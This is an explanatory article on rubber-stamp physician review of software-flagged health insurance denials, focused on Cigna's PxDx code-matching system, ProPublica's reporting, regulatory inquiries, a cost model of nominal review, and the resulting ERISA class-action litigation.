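# Rubber-stamp review of automated denials in health insurance and benefits claims

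## How a health insurer decides a claim and who must sign a denial

A health insurer in the United States can refuse to pay for care that a patient's doctor ordered. One ground for refusal is a lack of medical necessity, meaning that the insurer judges the treatment was not clinically justified. Laws, regulations and insurance contracts often require a doctor or another clinician to make such a refusal, or at least to review it before the insurer issues it.

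Insurers also use software to sort the millions of claims they receive, and in several disputed cases the software reportedly produced the refusal while the clinician did little more than sign it. In a nominal, or "rubber-stamp", review, a person signs a decision without examining what could change it. In the best-known case, the US investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal in one system. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

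### From claim to external review

Insurers check whether care is medically necessary, a process they call utilization review. Patients have challenged insurers' right to do this. When Blue Shield refused to pay for a three-day hospital stay ordered by John Sarchett's family physician, Sarchett argued that the treating doctor should have the final say on what was necessary. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1987, but it also held that doubts about a policy's wording count in the patient's favor. In *Legal Implications of Utilization Review*, a 1989 survey, the lawyer Helvestine reads the ruling as confirming that an insurer may disagree with the treating physician.

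A request begins when the hospital or doctor's office sends the insurer administrative details and clinical information about the patient. Software often checks the request first. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes), reported in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) that states and insurers mostly use rules-based algorithms. These apply simple if-then statements, such as "if the patient has a certain diagnosis, approve the test." The software may approve a request that satisfies the rules. Other requests go to a person, although some systems automatically return those with administrative problems, such as an incomplete form. Everyone MACPAC interviewed who used software for these decisions said that it never refused care on medical grounds, but they were describing their own systems, and MACPAC found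 that states have little means of checking.

A nurse usually sees the request first and compares it with written criteria for the diagnosis or the level of care. For *Utilization Review* (1992), the GAO, Congress's audit office, collected answers from 79 companies that reviewed care for insurers and employers. Nurses did much of the first-level review at these companies, and physicians took over when a case needed more medical knowledge or when someone appealed.

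If the nurse cannot approve the request, it goes to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs or contracts to decide whether care is medically necessary. Regulators told ProPublica they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, read the coverage policy and apply their own expertise.

After refusing a claim, the insurer sends a denial letter. For employer health plans, the *Claims procedure* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the letter to give specific reasons and cite the plan provisions behind them. If the reason is medical necessity, the plan must either explain the clinical judgment or offer to explain it free of charge on request. The second option lets a lawful letter be quite vague, and the patient cannot tell from it how long the doctor who signed it spent on the case.

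The same rule gives the patient at least 180 days to appeal. The person who decides the appeal must not be the one who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the denial was based on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional trained in the relevant field. These requirements are stricter than some insurers' earlier practice. At 16 of the companies in GAO's survey, the person who had recommended refusing a hospital admission also handled the first appeal. If the internal appeal fails, a patient with private coverage can usually ask for external review by someone independent of the plan.

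Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, went through all of these stages over a $350 blood test. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it in the fall of 2021. Early in 2022, Cigna, which managed his employer's plan, sent him a letter signed by a medical director, refusing payment on the ground that the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and in April a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though he needed the test to document one. In late June an outside doctor read the record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

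Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief, note that patients and doctors appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because patients struggle to understand the letters. They also cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide US Medicare benefits, in which insurers reversed nearly 82% of appealed denials. This suggests that many mistaken denials stand because nobody contests them, though it does not show that 82% of all denials are mistaken, since people presumably appeal the ones that look most wrong to them.

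### Before, during and after treatment

The effect of a denial on the patient depends on when it comes. Prior authorization is the insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. Patients who are refused then can go without the treatment, pay for it themselves or wait for an appeal, and they must choose between the opinion of their own clinician and that of a medical professional who has not met them. Employer plans must answer an urgent request within 72 hours and an ordinary one within 15 days, which they may be able to extend once by another 15.

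In concurrent review, the insurer authorizes a hospital or nursing-home stay up to a certain date and then decides, during treatment, whether to extend it. Much of the dispute over post-acute care (nursing, rehabilitation or home care after a hospital stay) is about these decisions. If the insurer refuses, the patient must leave by a set date or start paying. When an employer plan cuts short a course of treatment it had already approved, federal regulations require it to notify the patient early enough to appeal and get a decision before the benefit stops.

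Helvestine describes a case that shows the risks. In January 1977, Mrs. Wickline was recovering from surgery that Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, had approved. Complications had led to two more operations, and her doctor asked for eight extra days in hospital. A Medi-Cal nurse consulted a physician adviser and approved four. The surgeon sent her home when the four days ran out. Nine days later she returned with severe pain in her right leg, which surgeons eventually amputated. A jury awarded her $500,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 1986, reasoning that her own doctors had decided to discharge her and that none had appealed the refusal of the other four days. The court added that a payer could be liable if defects in the design or operation of its cost controls led it to refuse necessary care.

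The third kind is review after a request for payment, which KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) calls retrospective or post-claim review. The patient has already had the treatment, and the only open question is who pays. Employer plans have 30 days to refuse such a claim, again with one extension of 15 days. Cigna has stressed that its disputed system works at this stage and therefore never denies anyone care. That is true of the treatment in question, but the patient may still face a bill of several hundred dollars for a test that a doctor recommended.

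### Types of coverage and their regulators

In an insured plan, the insurer collects premiums and pays claims with its own money, and the state's insurance department regulates the insurer. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays the claims and hires a company to administer them. That company is often an insurer, so two patients with the same insurer's name on their cards may have quite different legal protections.

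The difference comes from ERISA, the 1974 federal law that governs most employer health plans. The US Department of Labor oversees its rules on claims and appeals, which apply to employer plans whether or not they buy insurance. But ERISA exempts self-funded private plans from most state insurance law. According to KFF, most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, so they cannot count on state laws about the role of software or clinicians in claims review. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended ERISA's claims rules across private insurance and gave people with private coverage the option of external review.

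ERISA also limits what members can sue for. Helvestine explains that where it applies, a patient cannot sue the reviewer for negligence or breach of contract and has only the remedies the statute provides. Mrs. Wickline could put her case to a jury because her coverage came from Medicaid, but a patient with the same injury and an employer plan might have had no such case.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, oversees Medicare Advantage plans. The government pays each plan a fixed amount per member, so a plan keeps more money when it pays for less care, other things being equal. States run Medicaid, often through private insurers under contract, and CMS supervises the states.

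### Why a clinician has to decide

By the late 1980s, the review industry's informal minimum standards included a rule that only licensed physicians should make denials. In 1990 the industry and medical associations set up an accreditation body, which adopted a similar rule that a physician must review any case in which the first reviewer does not recommend the care. Doctors and hospitals were complaining that reviewers kept patients from necessary treatment, and by GAO's count, 28 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on utilization review by 1992. Insurers have also written the requirement into their own policies. AmeriHealth's *Policy reminder regarding utilization review decisions* (2012) told doctors and hospitals that only physicians may refuse coverage for lack of medical necessity.

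Federal rules differ on whether a clinician must review a denial before it is issued. For Medicare Advantage, the *Organization determinations* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a physician or other qualified professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Insurers that run Medicaid plans must leave denials to "an individual" with appropriate expertise, but MACPAC found no equivalent federal rule for the part of Medicaid that states run directly. The ERISA claims rule requires a health professional's advice on appeal but not for the first denial. For many Americans with employer coverage, any requirement that a doctor sign the original denial must therefore come from another source, such as the terms of the plan.

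The main reason for the duty is that written criteria cannot settle every case. A determination of medical necessity is, in Helvestine's words, "always a judgment call". A rule that a certain procedure belongs in an outpatient clinic may be sound for nearly everyone but dangerous for a frail elderly patient, and someone has to be able to spot that patient.

The other reason is that an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, and a doctor whose professional standards apply to the decision is supposed to be a check on that. The check is imperfect when the insurer also pays the doctor. Helvestine mentions an unreported lawsuit with evidence that a medical director began systematically refusing one treatment after attending a finance committee meeting about its cost. Some rules try to address this directly, such as a 1991 Connecticut law that bars reviewers from receiving financial incentives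 based on how many denials they make.

### Two ways a review becomes nominal

A signature satisfies the letter of most of these rules, even if the review behind it is nominal. A review can be nominal because the reviewer has too little time or information to judge. Even a skilled, well-meaning doctor cannot notice that a patient is frail without opening the file. A review can also be nominal when the reviewer has the whole file and plenty of time but no freedom to disagree, because managers expect the answer to match the software's. Mello and colleagues discuss both problems under the heading "Toothless human-in-the-loop", where the human in the loop is a person who must approve what an automated system proposes. They also describe a subtler information problem, in which the reviewer reads a summary written by software that already suggests the expected conclusion.

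Lack of time and pressure to agree with the software leave different evidence. Lack of time shows up in handle time, the minutes a company records or expects for one case, and in whether anyone opened the patient's record. Pressure to agree shows up in staff targets, discipline, and how rarely reviewers override the software. The two problems also need different remedies, because an extra half hour per case doesn't help a nurse who will be punished for using it to reach a different decision from the software's.

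A quick decision does not prove that a reviewer failed to judge a request, since some requests are clear enough to decide in a minute. How much a reviewer must read is also open to dispute. In the Wickline case, which involved a 1977 review done without software, the physician adviser saw only the form that the patient's doctor had filled in. He did not look at her chart or call anyone, nobody wrote down a reason for the refusal, and at trial he could not remember one. Yet the appeals court did not criticize his procedure, which implied that the treating doctor was responsible for putting everything relevant on the form. Helvestine thought the evidence was overwhelming that Wickline had not needed to stay in hospital beyond her discharge. A thin review can therefore reach a defensible result, but this one would have reached the same result even if her chart had contained a good reason to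 keep her.

Fast approval and fast denial carry different risks. Software vendors report median approval times as short as 29 seconds, according to MACPAC, and few people object. If the software wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for unnecessary care, and the cost eventually reaches everyone who pays premiums or taxes. Unnecessary care can also harm patients. But a mistaken denial burdens one patient, who may be ill and has to appeal to correct it. Mello and colleagues therefore favor automating the approval of clear requests, which are the majority in prior authorization. For more complex requests, they want a medical professional to assess the case without a software summary that recommends denial, even if this saves less time.

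Limiting software to approvals does not entirely prevent rubber-stamped denials. Any claim the software doesn't approve reaches the reviewer already under suspicion, and if the reviewer signs a denial without examining the claim, the software has in effect made the decision. Nobody yet knows how often such denials are wrong, and MACPAC reports that no study has compared wrongful denials with and without automation.

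## Cigna's PxDx system: denials signed in batches

Cigna covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. For more than a decade it ran a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared bills for cheap tests and treatments with a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepted for each one. When a bill did not match the list, the software marked it for denial, and a medical director signed the denial in a batch with others. Much of what the public knows about PxDx comes from internal spreadsheets that recorded how many of these cases each doctor handled.

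### Why Cigna built it

Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary medical denial can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay such claims than to find out which ones it could refuse.

In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney to look for savings. Muney, a former pediatrician, had spent years advising insurers and private equity firms on cutting health plan costs. He said his group had already solved the same problem at UnitedHealthcare with a system that let doctors deny claims in bulk. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it uses such a system, but said its technology supports fast decisions that comply with the law.

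Muney says that he designed PxDx to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Cigna says the purpose is to speed up payment to doctors. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, was unconvinced, because Cigna had been paying these claims before PxDx existed. The software does pay matching claims quickly. But for at least one test that Cigna later added to the list, the company had previously paid every claim without review, so PxDx can hardly have paid those claims much faster.

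A former Cigna official who helped conceive the program said he and his colleagues thought such fast denials might fall into a legal gray zone. They sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it.

### From billing code to denial letter

The process starts with a list that, according to Cigna, contains about 50 low-cost procedures, including chemical peels, dermabrasion (a skin-smoothing treatment) and vitamin D tests. Cigna covers each procedure only for particular diagnoses. For vitamin D tests, it accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes.

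After treating a patient, the doctor's office sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. The software checks whether that pair is on the list. If it is, Cigna pays without anyone looking at the claim, which the company says happens 94% of the time. If not, the software sends the claim to a medical director. Cigna told state examiners that this took no more than two business days, according to the Delaware Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025).

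Accounts differ on what the medical director did next. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, from the trade publication Becker's, summarized Cigna's position that a physician reviewed each claim individually and received no more than 50 at a time. A former Cigna doctor also mentioned batches of 50, but told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said a batch took about ten seconds. Muney, who has defended the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, then repeatedly declined to answer further questions.

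The click put the medical director's electronic signature on every denial in the batch. The patient then received a letter in the director's name, refusing payment on the grounds that the treatment was not medically necessary. The treating doctor's office also got a letter, which Cigna says explained that the office could appeal or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code. The software would automatically pay a claim resubmitted this way, according to Cigna.

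A mismatch can occur because the test was unnecessary, because the office entered a vague or wrong code, or because the patient needed the test for a reason the list does not cover. A medical director could not tell which of these had happened from the codes alone and would have had to open the patient's file. Former employees say that medical directors did not see patient records in this process, and two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them lacked even the patient's race and gender.

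Resubmitting a claim is a sensible remedy for a mistyped code and is probably quicker than a doctor's review. Cigna also argues that its process is more generous than the Medicare process it was modeled on. According to Cigna, Medicare rejects a claim that lacks an appropriate diagnosis code and gives the doctor no chance to discuss it with a fellow doctor on the government's side. ProPublica describes Medicare's system differently, saying that it blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. An office that receives a coding rejection knows it has paperwork to fix, whereas a denial for lack of medical necessity implies a clinician's judgment, which many states require. Cigna's letters gave a medical reason for the denials, even though the company described a process of matching codes.

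In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) also described PxDx as software that is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It is fair to say that PxDx is not artificial intelligence, since it looks up codes on a list and does not learn from data. The claim that it is not an algorithm is harder to accept, because a fixed rule for comparing codes and routing claims is an algorithm in the usual sense of the word. Either way, the dispute is mainly about what the doctors did after the software had finished.

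### The vitamin D test

The claim for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test went through this system. His doctor had ordered the test for persistent bone pain, and the diagnosis code on the claim was apparently not among the 200 or so that Cigna accepts. The medical director who signed his denial letter refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month that year, according to records ProPublica reviewed. Van Terheyden, himself a physician, knew none of this, but the letter was so vague that he suspected its author had not taken much care.

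Cigna's rule is defensible as a general policy. The company cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine for its view that vitamin D testing does not change treatment unless the patient has a diagnosis that calls for it. That is a reason not to screen people who feel well. But a reviewer who asked for Van Terheyden's records would have learned that he had a symptom of deficiency and that the test had confirmed his doctor's suspicion before Cigna refused to pay.

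But more attention might not have been enough. The first denial seems to have gone wrong because the doctor didn't look at van Terheyden's case. The Cigna doctor who handled the appeal cited his records, but applied a criterion that nobody in his position could have met. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer sided with van Terheyden, noting that he risked a bone fracture without supplements.

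Cigna points out that it used PxDx only after treatment, and says most patients paid nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for the refused amount. Van Terheyden did receive a bill. In a 2014 presentation about adding a test to the list, Cigna's own staff noted a "potential for increased out of pocket costs".

### The doctors' scorecards

ProPublica published its investigation in March 2023 with The Capitol Forum, a news service that covers corporate conduct. The reporters interviewed former Cigna employees, several of whom spoke anonymously, and read internal documents. The main document was a spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors every month as a kind of scorecard. A column headed "PxDx" gave the number of cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials.

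Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter accounted for 121,000 of them in January and February. Another medical director handled more than 80,000 in the same period and a third more than 63,000, so these three probably signed most of the denials. None responded to the reporters.

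At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 PxDx denials that Cigna issued in two months would take one person 100 hours to review, or two and a half working weeks. The busiest doctor's 121,000 denials would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed. If she had spent five minutes on each file, which is not long for reading a medical record and a coverage policy, she would have needed about 10,000 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 340 hours in two months, so her caseload would have required about 30 doctors.

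The average of 1.2 seconds per claim allows for a few longer reviews if the doctors rushed through the rest, but not many. Even if they had spent no time at all on the other claims, they could have given a five-minute review to only one claim in 250.

Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. After publication it sent four complaints to ProPublica, which printed them with its answers. Cigna complained that the story had described refusals to pay as denials of care and had said doctors had an incentive to deny. ProPublica replied that the story had said neither. Cigna also complained that the story had given the impression that the company kept billions of dollars in savings and had implied that PxDx handled every claim. ProPublica replied that the estimate of billions came from Muney and that the story had explicitly said the system did not cover all claims. Cigna did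 not dispute the 300,000 denials or the 1.2 seconds in these complaints or in the longer defense it later put on its website.

The figures in that defense are compatible with the spreadsheets. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims that the software did not pay automatically, PxDx processed about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. Cigna also says that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These figures may well be true, but the 94% measures how often the codes matched. It doesn't show that doctors examined the other 6%, and nobody outside the company knows how many flagged claims medical directors decided to pay.

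Muney's better argument for speed was that making doctors review every mismatch by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require Cigna to hire many more of them, which adds to the cost of medicine. If the list is right for nearly everyone, those doctors would mostly be confirming what the software had already established. But in that case the signature adds nothing, and patients depend entirely on the accuracy of the list. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that an insurer's doctors are expected under state law to be objective and flexible in each case, which would be difficult for a medical director who was truly rubber-stamping the software's output. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, doubted that a review lasting seconds could satisfy his state's requirement of a thorough and fair investigation. Whether it does is one of the questions in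 the lawsuits that followed.

### Why nominal review pays

When an insurer denies a claim, it keeps the money it would have paid. Against that it must set the cost of the review, the claims it ends up paying after an appeal, and the cost of handling those appeals. For an average denial this gives:

gain = *v* − *c* − *a* × (*r* × *v* + *h*)

Here *v* is the value of the claim, *c* the cost of the first review, *a* the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of appealed denials that the insurer or an outside reviewer reverses (the overturn rate), and *h* the cost of handling an appeal.

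In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. The test takes about an hour, costs a few hundred dollars, and checks heart rate, sweating and balance for signs of nerve damage from diabetes or autoimmune disease. Cigna was paying for all of these tests without review. According to a company presentation obtained by ProPublica, adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs. Cigna added it despite expecting that this would also "create a negative customer experience".

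From those figures, *v* is about $135 per denial. This is less than the price of the test, and the figures in the presentation may already exclude some reversals or the share that patients pay anyway. If so, the sums below slightly understate the gain. In another document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so *a* is 5%.

The remaining values are assumptions. The former executives said a full review costs "a few hundred dollars", so the assumed cost is $300 each for a first review and an appeal. The assumed rate for a doctor's time is $150 an hour, so a 1.2-second signature costs five cents. The assumed overturn rate is 50%, because Cigna has not published one for PxDx denials.

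| First review | Share of denials appealed | Insurer's gain per denial |
|---|---|---|
| Full review, $300 | 5% | −$183 |
| Signature, 5 cents | 0.2% | $134 |
| Signature, 5 cents | 5% | $117 |
| Signature, 5 cents | 20% | $61 |
| Signature, 5 cents | 50% | −$49 |

A denial with a full review costs the insurer more than the claim was worth, so it would do better to pay the claim, as Cigna had been doing. If the reviewer only signs the denial, the insurer gains $117. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cost of the first review, so denying cheap tests makes financial sense only when that review is nominal or close to it.

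The assumed overturn rate hardly affects this result. With 5% of patients appealing, the gain is about $120 if every appeal fails and $113 if every appeal succeeds. An insurer gains only about $7 less from a mistaken denial than from a correct one, if people appeal both equally often. They probably appeal mistaken ones more, which would widen the gap somewhat. Still, an insurer that considered only this calculation would have little reason to spend money finding its mistakes. Howrigon described this reasoning to ProPublica by asking, "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

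He was describing an incentive, and Cigna did not deny everything. The model also omits two ways doctors' offices respond to denials. Some resubmit the claim with a different code and get paid without an appeal, which costs the insurer as much as a reversal. Others may stop ordering a test that Cigna often refuses, which saves the insurer more than the table shows. That saving is justified if the test was useless.

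Cigna says that it does not profit from denying claims, that the savings go to its clients, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny. This is largely right for self-funded plans, because the employer pays the claims and so keeps the $135. Cigna may still benefit indirectly, since an administrator that holds down medical costs is easier to sell to employers. Where Cigna is the insurer, it pays claims with its own money, so a denial saves it money at least until premiums adjust. Muney was certain that the approach had helped the corporate bottom line and had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". He gave no breakdown, and Cigna gave ProPublica no evidence of how much it saved or passed on.

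### What cheaper appeals would change

The sum depends heavily on how few people appeal, and Cigna's estimate of 5% may be high. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) against the company alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and that Cigna knows it. According to federal data reported by PBS, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them.

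Surveys give a much higher appeal rate. Unell (2026), in the patient-advocacy newsletter *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, cites a survey of more than 4,500 privately insured adults in which about half of those who reported a denial in their household had appealed. The federal data include every refused claim, even small ones that nobody noticed, while survey respondents presumably remember the denials that hurt them. Most PxDx denials are probably among the small ones.

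If an appeal over a $135 claim has even odds of success, it is worth about $67 on average to whoever would otherwise pay. That hardly justifies an evening of insurance paperwork, but software can now do much of the work. Unell reports that patients are using AI to contest denials, and GetMyYes' web page *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* offers an appeal packet for $5 and a fuller service for $20.

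Under the assumptions above, a signed denial stops saving the insurer money once patients appeal more than about 37% of denials. An overturn rate of 80% would lower that threshold only to 33%, because most of the insurer's loss comes from the $300 it spends handling each appeal, whether or not the patient wins. If appeals became common enough, an insurer would do better to go back to paying cheap claims, or to examine them properly before denying them.

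It could also make appeals cheaper to reject. If appeals cost nothing to handle and half succeeded, the insurer would still keep about $67 per denial even if every patient appealed. Cheap appeals therefore discourage nominal review only if someone has to actually review each appeal. The federal rules on appeals in employer plans are meant to ensure that, but the doctor who reviews the appeal can also sign quickly.

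Cheap software for appealing denials will not help patients who never see a bill. If Cigna is right that doctors in its network absorb the cost of most PxDx denials, it is the doctors who have a reason to appeal, and the software's effect will depend mainly on whether their offices start using it to automate appeals.

### The official inquiries

The Connecticut Insurance Department came across PxDx before the press did. In 2022 it examined 182 of Cigna's review files from late 2020, and in December it fined the company $8,500 for late decisions and faulty notices. The department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) contains only one recommendation specific to PxDx, that Cigna move a paragraph in its denial letters so that two web links appear together.

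The investigation three months later drew a much stronger reaction. On May 16, 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, wrote to Cigna asking for every memo on the legality of PxDx, the number of claims each medical director had denied, and how often patients appealed and won. With the appeal figures, the model above could use a real overturn rate instead of an assumed one. She noted that in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and won about 80% of the time. If PxDx denials were similar, people were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. But prior authorization usually concerns more expensive treatment, so the comparison may not hold.

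Several state regulators told ProPublica they would look into the matter. Mike Kreidler, Washington's insurance commissioner, called routine denial for profit "abhorrent" and said he and other commissioners were searching their complaint records for signs of it. California's insurance department said it was looking closely at how insurers handle claims, and Delaware's said the article would probably warrant a closer look. A senior official at the US Department of Labor expected the department to take "a hard look". The two organizations that accredit health insurers, URAC and the National Committee for Quality Assurance, opened investigations.

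Only Delaware appears to have published a result on PxDx. Its examination was mainly a follow-up to an earlier one on mental health coverage, but it covered January 2022 to March 2024, which included the two months in the spreadsheets. The examiners asked Cigna how long a medical director spent on each case. In the same paragraph, the Delaware Department of Insurance says both that Cigna provided this information and that the company could not give an average. If Cigna could not, that is surprising, because reporters had obtained an average of 1.2 seconds from its internal spreadsheets.

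The examiners then checked Cigna's procedures and all 19 first-level appeals of PxDx decisions that the company listed. They faulted Cigna for acknowledging six appeals late and deciding six late, but cited no violation in how the doctors had signed the original denials. Perhaps the procedure complied with Delaware law, but appeal files are also a poor way to detect rubber-stamping, because they mostly document what happened after a patient appealed, and the great majority of patients never do.

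Cigna told the examiners that it had stopped using PxDx in December 2023, nine months after the investigation appeared, and had not replaced it with another automated system for Delaware policies during the period they examined. The published report gives no reason for the decision, and it is unclear whether Cigna stopped everywhere or only in Delaware.

In April 2026 Cigna agreed to pay Maine a larger penalty, $110,000, for how it handled prior authorizations and appeals in the summer of 2023. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Consent Agreement and Order* does not mention PxDx. It lists late decisions and missing notices. It also lists 17 first-level appeals, out of 84 that examiners sampled, in which the reviewers did not count as clinical peers under the state's rules. Examiners can check for all of these faults using dates, letters and job titles, but Maine would have needed something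 like the scorecards to find out whether a doctor read a claim before signing.

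## The lawsuits over PxDx: whether signing counts as deciding

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California on July 24, 2023, four months after ProPublica published Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (2023). Another group, led by Amy Snyder, sued in Connecticut that November. Both cases are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position.

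The California plaintiffs say software decided whether care was medically necessary, although Cigna's plan documents promised that a medical director would. Cigna replies that medical directors reviewed the claims and signed off on the denials. The plaintiffs belonged to employer plans, so they sued mainly under ERISA. Members of Medicare Advantage plans have made similar arguments in contract claims against other insurers.

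### "By a Medical Director"

In its August 2024 *Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support*, Cigna asked the California court to throw out the case. It pointed out that by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors had used PxDx to deny payments in batches. Cigna argued that if doctors were denying the claims, the company had done what the plan documents required.

Many employer plans let the administrator interpret the plan's wording, and courts then overturn only unreasonable interpretations. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, March 31, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd assumed that this standard applied to Cigna and still rejected its interpretation. He held that the plan's wording plainly ruled out letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

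He cited an earlier case about a disability plan that used the phrase "each and every" to describe the job duties a worker could no longer perform. The appeals court rejected a literal reading under which a worker who could still do a single trivial task would not count as disabled, which would have excluded almost everyone who was conscious. By the same logic, a promise that a medical director will decide means little if one click fulfills it.

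The federal claims rule does not itself require a clinician for the first denial, so Drozd's reading helps members whose plan documents promise a decision by a medical director, but may not help those whose documents lack that promise.

Drozd did not say how much a doctor must do. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he assumed that Cigna's doctors never opened patient files and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna intends to prove that the doctors looked at the codes and the coverage policy before signing. If it succeeds, the court will have to decide whether a doctor who looks at the same codes the software has just compared is making a decision or repeating the software's.

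### What survived the motion to dismiss

The six named plaintiffs each sued Cigna for the benefits it had refused to pay, for breaching its duties to plan members, and for unfair competition under California law. The ruling was mixed. Bloomberg Government headlined its report *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), while InsuranceNewsNet's headline was *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

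| Plaintiff | Benefits | Breach of fiduciary duty | California unfair competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow | Dismissed | Dismissed, no standing | Dismissed, no standing |
| Rentsch | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed, too late |
| Dababneh | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Abbas | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |

All the plaintiffs lost the benefits claim because an ERISA plaintiff has to identify the plan term that entitles them to payment. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy on when a transvaginal ultrasound is medically necessary, but Drozd held that the policy was a guideline for judging claims, not part of the plan. The other plaintiffs relied on a general promise to pay for "covered health services", which he found too vague. So a patient cannot win just by showing that a claim fits a coverage policy, even though Cigna can refuse a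 claim for not fitting one.

In a footnote, Drozd mentioned reprocessing, a remedy the plaintiffs had not requested. A court can order an insurer to reprocess a claim if the insurer applied the wrong standard and the patient might be entitled to benefits under the right one. For patients who complain that no doctor considered their case, a proper review is arguably the most fitting remedy.

The second claim is that Cigna breached its duty as a fiduciary, a person or company that manages a plan on its members' behalf and must act in their interest and follow the plan's terms. Cigna did not dispute in its motion that it was acting as a fiduciary. Drozd concluded that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach because, by their account, Cigna had let PxDx make a decision that the plan reserved for a medical director.

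This claim does not depend on whether the care was necessary. Even a patient whose vitamin D test was useless could argue that the plan promised a doctor's decision about it. But ERISA allows only "equitable" relief for such a breach, which includes an injunction (a court order to change a practice) but generally not an order to pay overdue benefits. The plaintiffs also want Cigna to give up money it gained from the denials. Drozd found that they could at least seek an injunction and did not decide whether they could seek other relief. Cigna told Delaware's examiners that it stopped using PxDx in December 2023. If it stopped everywhere, an injunction against the system would change little.

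The California claim relies on a state law that allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because its doctors reviewed the claims and then approved or denied them. Drozd was not persuaded, writing that on the facts the plaintiffs alleged, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

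Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California claim. ERISA overrides most state laws that relate to employer plans but exempts those that regulate insurance. To be exempt, a law must be aimed at insurers and substantially affect how they and their customers share risk. Drozd found that the California law met both conditions. Under the law, Californians can no longer accept decisions by software in exchange for a lower premium. He added that requiring professional review probably leads insurers to pay more claims, and pointed to the plaintiffs' allegation that PxDx let Cigna deny claims it had previously paid.

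That reasoning may not help members of self-funded plans, which ERISA exempts from most state insurance law. Drozd described the plaintiffs' plans as insured. In its response to the complaint, Cigna (2025) described them as plans that employers sponsored and Cigna administered, which could also describe self-funded plans. If the employers paid the claims themselves, Cigna could reopen the question.

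### Which process denied the claim?

The case is named after Kisting-Leung, but Cigna said it had not used PxDx to deny her ultrasound. In federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning an injury that results from the conduct they are challenging. A refused payment was enough for standing on the benefits claim. The other two claims challenged the use of PxDx, so each plaintiff needed a denial processed through it.

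Cigna submitted a sworn declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. She said that after every PxDx denial, Cigna sends the patient and the doctor's office a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy it applied. There were no such letters for Kisting-Leung, Thornhill or Bredlow, so she concluded that their claims had not gone through PxDx. The plaintiffs objected that she hedged parts of her declaration with words like "typically", but they offered no evidence of their own.

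Drozd applied the summary judgment standard to this one issue. Under that standard, a judge examines the evidence and decides an issue without a trial if there is no real dispute about the facts. Drozd found no real dispute that PxDx had not denied these three patients' claims, but he made no finding about how doctors used the system on other patients' claims. Some press reports wrongly called the whole order a summary judgment, perhaps because he used that standard for one part of it.

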